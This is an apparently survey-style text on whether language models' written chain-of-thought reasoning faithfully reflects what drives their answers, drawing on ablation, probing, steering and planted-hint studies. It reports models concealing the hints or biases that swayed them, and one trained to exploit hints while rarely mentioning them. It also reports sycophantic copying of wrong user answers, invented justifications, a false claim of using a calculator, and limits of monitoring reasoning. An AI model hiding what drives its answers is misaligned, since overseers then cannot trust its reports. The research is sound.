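The ranges run from the least to the most affected model. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. But reasoning can still change an answer that is available early. On anachronisms, the models rarely needed the reasoning, yet they switched to the wrong answer more than half the time when the written reasoning supported it.

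As with ablation, an unchanged answer doesn't rule out that the reasoning contributed when it was there.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed a single step in a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and 40.9% on BBH (a set of harder reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often on the sets where it was less accurate.

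That comparison mixes difficulty with the type of error, because the arithmetic problems received altered numbers and the other two sets received false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried other combinations of problem and error. False statements misled the model in 6.5% of cases on school arithmetic, and altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on BBH's multi-step arithmetic. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty, but the type of error seems to matter too, because false statements misled the model in only about a fifth of cases on the BBH tasks that involve computation, including the same multi-step arithmetic.

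Recovering from a bad step doesn't prove that the model had its answer from the start, since it can work the problem out again from the question.

Corruption tests can also measure the effect of a stated answer rather than the reasoning before it. The worked solutions in many sets of mathematics problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that this line causes much of the apparent effect of corruption. Corrupting the last third of the solutions cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, but only from 96% to 92% when Garcia removed the answer line first.

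Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. On a different version of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong final line 59% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the wrong answer appeared in a header before the question. The smaller models seem to copy an answer that comes right before their own, even when the steps above it lead to a different one.

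Copying could also explain some of Jia and Mu's results, since some of their false statements asserted a wrong answer. But all five types of false statement misled the model at similar rates on BBH, between 32% and 44%, so copying is unlikely to be the main cause.

A stricter test is to predict the exact answer that a change should produce. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models a list of facts about invented words and asked questions that took two to six steps to answer. The models wrote down the word they found at each step. The researchers then replaced the activations at one of these words with those from a run in which that step had led to a different word, a method called an interchange intervention.

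Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers inserted the same activations at a random position. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave it 54.8% of the time, and its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones. This is strong evidence that the larger model, at least, computes its answer from the values in its written steps. The result agrees with the river comparisons, where reasoning made Qwen3 models rely more on the lengths they had learned. But the words were invented, so the models had no stored answers to use, and their reasoning may matter less on familiar questions.

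Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time when the written word was edited instead of its activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much models rely on their reasoning. The activation swaps may also just be less complete, since swapping the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B solve 200 arithmetic problems and made it answer after each step of its own reasoning. It got 1.5% right from the question alone, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% with the full reasoning. Of the problems it solved with the full reasoning, it answered fewer than 4% correctly after the first step. So a model that copies the last line of a finished solution can still depend on the steps when it writes its own solution.

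Easier questions give a different result. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer by using a probe on the activations so far, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having another model read the text and report any answer it indicated.

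On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the text revealed the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and mostly improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference as

$$\text{gap} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average rate at which a method's accuracy rises during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two models differed considerably on the hard questions.

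One MMLU question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning started. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2. The prediction changed when the reasoning reached the difference between the two versions, which suggests that the model changed its answer as it wrote.

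Apparent changes of mind in the text were about twice as common, per step, in responses where the probe was not confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the expressions of doubt are mostly genuine. However, they found no consistent order, with doubt following a shift in the probe's prediction in some cases and preceding it in others.

One response can contain both reasoning that determines the answer and reasoning that follows it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and recorded their confidence $p_i$ in the answer they gave. They then found the sentence that raised it most:

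$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For GPT-OSS 20B on mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Depending on the task, it came 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning and 13–23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's.

The researchers also altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning. When they did this in the text up to the jump and discarded the rest, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept all the text and altered only the part after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. Only the second condition left the earlier text intact, which may explain part of the difference.

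Many of the later sentences look like checks, and Scalena and colleagues conclude that these sentences have little or no influence on the answer. But a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so they might still matter when there is a mistake to find. The study excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so it doesn't show how often a model has the answer before it writes its first sentence of reasoning.

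### Probing before the first word

Cox and colleagues looked for the model's answer in its activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and for those it went on to answer "no", and took the difference as a direction, a common steering method. They then scored new questions by how closely their activations matched this direction.

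They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the five models, the AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 for anachronisms and social judgments, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

Reasoning raised the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, by 9.7 percentage points, so the low scores on that task make sense if the models work out the answers as they write. But reasoning raised accuracy on sports by almost as much, 9.4 points, and the AUC for sports was above 0.9 for four of the five models.

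Detecting the correct answer instead of the model's own choice can't explain all of the probe's high scores. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored only 67.2% on anachronisms after reasoning, yet the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUC of 0.988, so it was probably predicting many of the model's mistakes too.

Even so, a model may be unable to give a readable answer without its reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B on sports, the AUC was 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. The ellipsis may have confused the model, which scored 77.8% when the prompt instead asked for an answer without reasoning. But that was still well below its 89.0% with reasoning.

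In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of decision, whether to call a tool such as a weather service. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Probes predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

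Some of this success may come from features of the request that make the decision easy to predict. For example, some prompts offered no tools, and a probe could detect the empty tool list even if the model had made no decision.

A probe cannot always predict a decision early in the model's reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as predictions from the text alone. It reached 0.976 only at the end. *Why2Speak* warns that by then the probe may be reading information that the model copied from its own explanation.

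### The next word or the final answer

When a model weighs several options in writing, its activations just before it names each one must help produce that name. A probe for the final answer might therefore detect a name the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with logic puzzles that have several possible answers. In responses that mentioned a wrong candidate before the correct one, they took the activations at the token just before that first mention. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer.

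For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, where chance was 23.4%. The second was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. Chance is higher for the next candidate because it is never the correct answer in these cases, which leaves one fewer option. The researchers compared how far each probe exceeded chance:

$$\Delta = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

The final answer became readable to a probe just before the model wrote it. The probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

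In a small exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the model's activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then wrote the second candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. Evidently, the model could mention a candidate without being committed to choosing it.

The pattern was the opposite when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the probe for the next option mentioned. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40.2 points even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model ended up with a wrong answer, this probe predicted that answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time.

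This fits the finding by Boppana and colleagues that answers to recall questions are readable early. But the model, task, probe type and positions all differed from those in the puzzle experiment. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors but couldn't, because some of their probes failed to train.

The confound is a smaller problem for Cox and colleagues because their probes stopped at the colon, just before the reasoning begins and usually several sentences before the answer. Such a probe could still pick up what the model is about to write in its first sentence, for example that the iPhone didn't exist in 1945.

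### Steering the early answer

To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model generated. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, and pushed it towards the wrong answer. As a baseline, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction.

The probe's direction changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. The random vectors also changed up to about 50% of answers at high strengths, which suggests general damage.

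The steered models often wrote reasoning that failed in one of two ways:

- In confabulation, the model invented a false premise that supported the wrong answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which would make the free throw plausible.
- In non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement that limes were the cheapest implausible.

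Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation, or inventing false premises, shows that the model can still reason, because it has to choose falsehoods that fit the answer. Non-entailment, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, suggests that the answer can change without going through the written argument. These points apply to only some of the responses. In a sample of 200, an automated judge labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, but 108 had both problems, and many of those may come from general damage to the model.

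The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have favoured "yes" or "no" directly. Cox and colleagues suggest checking for this by stopping the intervention before the answer. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. They suggest that training this model to reason may have made its answers depend more on its written reasoning.

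Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. They report that steering reversed between 7% and 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest steering, the rates for models that reasoned first ranged from 11%, when they tried to stop GLM-Z1-9B from calling tools, to 79%, when they tried to make the same model call tools on the other benchmark. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

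When steering changed the model's decision, the written reasoning often changed to justify the new one. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. Under steering, it reasoned that the volume tool must be the relevant one and set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two automated judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

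This pattern would appear if the model made its decision first and then justified it, but also if steering distorted the reasoning and that reasoning led to the tool call. These researchers also applied the vector throughout the response. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first, making an unwanted tool call in 62% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 29% when it answered directly. So the written reasoning may have been part of how steering changed the decision, although steering also acted on more tokens in the longer responses.

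### Early answers and associative answers

Language models can compute a good deal while reading the prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally identifies Texas and uses it to reach Austin. So detecting an answer before the model writes its reasoning doesn't show whether the model reached it by computation or by association.

An early "implausible" for the sentence about Messi could come from retrieving his sport and the sport that has free throws, then finding that they differ. It could also come from the fact that "Messi" and "free throw" rarely appear together. The probes used by Cox and colleagues might give the same reading in both cases. When the researchers translated the probe directions into words, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels, and either process could activate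 such a concept.

The logical deduction results are weak evidence of some computation. Without written reasoning, the five models scored 62–78% on questions about the order of objects, where guessing gives about 50%. Books on a shelf have no usual order, so associations between the words should help little. But a simple heuristic, such as taking the first object mentioned to be the leftmost, could account for part of the score.

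The car wash question is a better candidate for an early answer that relies on a misleading cue. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Jo generated 210 responses from Qwen3-8B, of which 194 recommended walking and 10 recommended driving. Letting the model reason at length first made little difference. Jo then examined 22 responses with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. From activations just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of them, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" in only 4 of 23 cases.

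So the model may have leaned towards walking and occasionally overcome this at the last moment. The evidence is thin, because the samples are small and the oracle's success depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. Most of these readings also came after the model had written some text, so they don't show that it leaned towards walking before it began writing. Even if it did, the lean might come from a heuristic about short distances rather than just an association between words.

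A late answer may also involve little computation. In Garcia's experiments, some models answered after a full set of correct steps but repeated a wrong final line instead of using those steps.

Conflict items, in which association and calculation favor different answers, could separate when an answer appears from where it comes from. A researcher could ask whether 6 kg of popcorn or 4 kg of iron is heavier, and probe the model for its answer just before the reasoning begins. If the model has already compared the weights, the probe should return "popcorn", then "iron" when the 6 is changed to a 2. If the early answer comes from an association between iron and heaviness, the probe should return "iron" both times. If the probe returned "iron" for the 6 kg question but the model ended with "popcorn", the model would have used the written steps to overcome the association.

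## Whether stated reasons name what drove the answer

Suppose a model chooses the Nile over the Danube because the Nile is more famous, then justifies the choice by giving both rivers' lengths. The explanation is plausible, because it sounds right and supports the answer, and a reader can use it to check the answer. But it isn't faithful, because the lengths did not cause the choice.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements:

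- Causal relevance: each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated steps and not from something else, such as a hint.
- Completeness: the explanation mentions every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the steps follow the standards of good reasoning. This requirement is less strict, because a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning accurately.

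An explanation can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose a model is comparing the lengths of two rivers, and one river's fame makes the model overestimate its length. The model writes down both lengths and picks the larger. Changing either figure enough would change the answer, so the written comparison helped determine it. But the explanation is incomplete because it omits the influence of the river's fame. An explanation could omit the influence of a priming word in the same way.

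### Planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, its reasoning should mention the hint, and the researchers check whether it does.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's worked examples. According to Barez and colleagues, biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment as a test of the idea that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The reasoning stayed roughly the same while the answers changed, so the idea was wrong.

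In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two early reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for exploiting hints, it learned to use them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

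Training a model to reason seems to make it more likely to name what drove its answer. Using a different set of hints, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. On average, hints moved between 20.2% and 44.6% of a model's answers to the suggested option. Young then calculated

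$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 69.7% over all 10,276 changed answers. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledging a hint were broader, and the model may have changed between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore describes how a model responds to a particular set of hints rather than a fixed property of the model.

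Some of the answers counted as changed by a hint may have changed for other reasons. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. A model whose answer varies between runs might have switched to the suggested option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the stated reasoning to mention.

Readers who see only the final response learn much less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

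Hints are also an imperfect test of associative priming, because a model that follows a professor's opinion may be treating it as evidence, which is often sensible. A purer test would add an irrelevant word to the prompt, like the random words Niu and colleagues used to study contextual entrainment.

### Which cues go unreported

The type of hint made a large difference in Young's study. These are the results for the five types that added text to the prompt:

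| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged (main judge) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contained this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
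| Someone had taken this answer from a restricted database | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second method accepted certain key phrases as enough and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. The large gap for the professor's opinion suggests that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. This cue counts as unreported in those cases only if reporting it requires more than a mention.

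A model may also be more likely to acknowledge hints it rejects than hints it finds helpful. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler cue, the user's own opinions, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model either received a short summary of the user's politics or had to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search.

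The researchers counted a preference as reported only if the reasoning expressed a decision to tailor the answer to it. If $F$ is the share of answers that match the preference and $V$ is the share of those answers whose reasoning reports the decision, then

$$\text{unreported use} = F(1 - V)$$

For example, if half of the answers match and the reasoning reports the decision in 60% of those, unreported use is 20%.

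All 15 models reported preferences less often when they had to infer them, and also when the information came through a tool rather than a user message. The rate of unreported use was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. The difference between summaries and raw material remained when the researchers compared cues that models rated about equally clear.

Asking the models to attribute all relevant information to its source reduced the gap in unreported use between tools and user messages in seven models. But in four of these, the gap shrank mostly because unreported use became more common with user messages.

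The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the user's preference 43–58% of the time, so some matches may be coincidences. To limit this, the researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

### Omissions without a planted hint

Explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. When asked in separate prompts whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. At least one argument had to be wrong, and a preference for answering "yes" or "no" may have influenced both.

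The researchers also found that models corrected errors in their written reasoning without mentioning it. For example, a model might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step. The 13 can't have come from the written calculation. On difficult competition problems, models occasionally made a nonsensical leap and still reached the correct answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unreported cues in decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Their method works without a list of suspected biases:

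1. A language model reads some of the applications and proposes features that might affect the decision.
2. It rewrites each application in two versions, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. If the feature shifts the decisions significantly, another model checks the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. The feature counts as unreported if no more than 30% of these responses cite it as a reason.

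Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, while the stated reason for the approval was that creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

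In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without reporting it, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone or showed good English. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Most of these effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

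Models differ in how often they mention such features. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%, sometimes only to call it irrelevant.

These results are stronger evidence about averages than about individual decisions. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is about 90 extra approvals. The model answered each version only once, and some decisions would probably have changed if it had answered the same version again. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention religion may be accurate.

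### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out where a written step came from. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78.

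The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the 4 the user gave. Features for that 4 combined with features for dividing by 5 to produce 0.8, which the model then wrote as the value of the cosine. The features for 5 took input from both the question and the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5, so the multiplication the model was about to do helped determine the cosine value.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. It again wrote 0.8, but by a different route:

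| | Cosine problem | Square root problem |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the written 0.8 | The user's 4, divided by 5 | The square root of 64, which is 8 |
| When the user suggests another answer | The written steps change to reach it | The model still finds 8 and the correct answer |

Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model's answer to the cosine problem away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. Changing the user's suggestion is a simpler test, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers labelled the features.

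The backwards route is a real computation, and the model divides correctly, but one of the inputs is the user's guess, which has no effect on the cosine. Editing the written reasoning might not reveal this problem. If a researcher changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well answer 3, which would show that the answer depends on the text. The text would still be unfaithful about the source of the 0.8.

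In another version of the cosine problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, though it could have missed one. The graphs also couldn't show why the model used the hint for the cosine but not for the square root, because they don't explain the model's attention patterns. The researchers chose these problems with a good idea of what they would find, so the results don't show how often models work backwards in ordinary use.

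### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Claude 3.5 Haiku also misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but models can sometimes describe their decisions fairly accurately. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences that they could not have read about.

They invented 100 choices, each made on behalf of a different character. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100 and scored each option $o$ by

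$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the normalised value of attribute $i$. The character always preferred the option with the higher score. The weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no guide to them.

The experiment then had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, without ever showing it the weights.
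2. They had it make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it had learned. These had a correlation of 0.84 with the original weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. It couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices, because they weren't in the prompt.

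The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at about 0.5. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, did little better than chance at guessing them.

The researchers next used 50 of the characters to train the models to report their weights, and tested them on the other 50. They also tested the models on choices by new characters, for which the models relied on their existing preferences.

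| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New preferences, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

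Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found for people in similar tests is about 0.8.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. Even perfect reports would probably correlate with the learned weights at less than 1, because the learned weights are estimated from a limited number of choices.

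The new preferences provide the best evidence of self-knowledge because their weights were random. Existing preferences are easier to guess. A model might report that it values a larger condo by guessing from what most people prefer, and training could have made it better at such guesses.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models examine their own activations. They may have learned to describe certain weights as a side effect of learning to choose by them. The regression only approximates the model's choices, so researchers can learn from an accurate report which attributes matter and how much, but not how the network combines them. The researchers asked for the weights directly, whereas hint studies measure what a model mentions without being asked.

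Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about activations. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the target and fine-tuned several models, including a copy of the target, to explain it. There were three types of question:

- what kind of text activates a given feature
- how the output would change if a researcher replaced certain activations
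- how the answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, such as a hint that the answer is B

The researchers used descriptions from standard interpretability methods as references for training and scoring. On features left out of training, the copy's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the references. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained version of the model scored 40. A different model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, scored 70, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.

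This supports the idea that a model has some privileged access to its own activations, but similarity between the explainer and the target could explain much of the advantage. Two close relatives of the target, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77. Llama 3.1 70B improved to 74 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the target's activations into the 70B model's format. Perhaps a good explainer mainly needs activations organised like the target's, even if it is a different model.

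The reference descriptions are also imperfect, so high scores show agreement with existing methods but not necessarily with what the features do. Still, training a model to predict the effect of removing a hint addresses the gap that hint studies find in stated reasons.

### The dispute over reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain its answer without further checks, partly because many parts of a network work in parallel. A text describes one step at a time, so it tends to leave out some of the routes to an answer. They also argue that researchers trust written reasoning too readily. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought from excerpts. In 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical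 papers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint studies count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that happens in a network, so leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

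They also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect passes through the written reasoning. In its standard form, the effect on an answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \text{no cue, text written with cue}) - P(a \mid \text{no cue, text written without cue})$$

If the difference is positive, the text carries some of the cue's influence after the cue is removed from the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava found that this can happen with hints that the text never mentions.

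A model's stated reasoning can affect its decision and still leave out part of what drove it. For example, a mention of religion might lead a model to describe a loan applicant's debt as too high, and that description might lead it to reject the loan. The reasoning would have affected the decision, but the applicant would not learn from it that religion mattered.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead asks whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, and reports that it might. METR compares written reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning, and a scratchpad can reveal a lot without recording every influence.

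This argument is strongest when a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested hints that a model had to decode, such as an expression in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) whose value gave the suggested answer. A model that can't decode the hint in its activations has to write out the calculation, which reveals that it is using the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extends the experiment to eleven models and more kinds of puzzle. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it without writing. But nobody had told them to hide it, so the result may not apply to a model with a reason to conceal something.

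Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be a necessary part of the computation on difficult tasks and is useful for monitoring. The two sides therefore disagree less about hard problems than about questions a model can answer without writing out its reasoning first.

On those easier questions, a cue can leave the reasoning with little effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared responses to 100 questions with and without a cue. At least one reasoning step affected the answer in 58% of the responses without the cue and 15% of those with it.

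*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares arithmetic questions with knowledge questions. In each prompt, a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the model could otherwise answer correctly. When the final version of Tulu, an open model, answered immediately, it adopted the suggestion 90% of the time on arithmetic and 96% on knowledge questions. When it reasoned first, the rates fell to 1% and 65%. Working through a sum gives the model a new result to compare with the suggestion, whereas writing about a fact may only repeat what the model already recalled. Across Tulu and a second model, OLMo 2, 109 written arguments on knowledge questions ended with the user's wrong answer. A keyword search for mentions of the suggestion flagged two of these arguments, but neither actually mentioned it.

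A user's political preferences are another cue that a model can follow without written calculation. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether eight other models had tailored their answers to such preferences. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it read both the reasoning and the answer, at most 0.02 higher than when it read the answer alone. When the preference came through a tool, the researchers found no clear improvement from adding the reasoning.

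## Dual-process theory and the pull of believable conclusions

People also give reasons that don't explain their choices. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and no 3 can break the rule. About 10% of people get this right. Most pick A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions, and defend their choice by appealing to the task's logic.

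In the 1970s, Wason and Jonathan Evans suggested that one mental process produces such choices and another produces the reasons. Similar ideas appeared in other areas of psychology, and Daniel Kahneman popularized them in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He described a fast, automatic, intuitive System 1 and a slow, effortful, deliberate System 2.

### What the theory claims

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, avoid the word "system" because it suggests that the brain contains exactly two of them. They distinguish two types of processing instead:

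- Type 1 processing is autonomous. It runs whenever its trigger appears and makes little use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they think about it.
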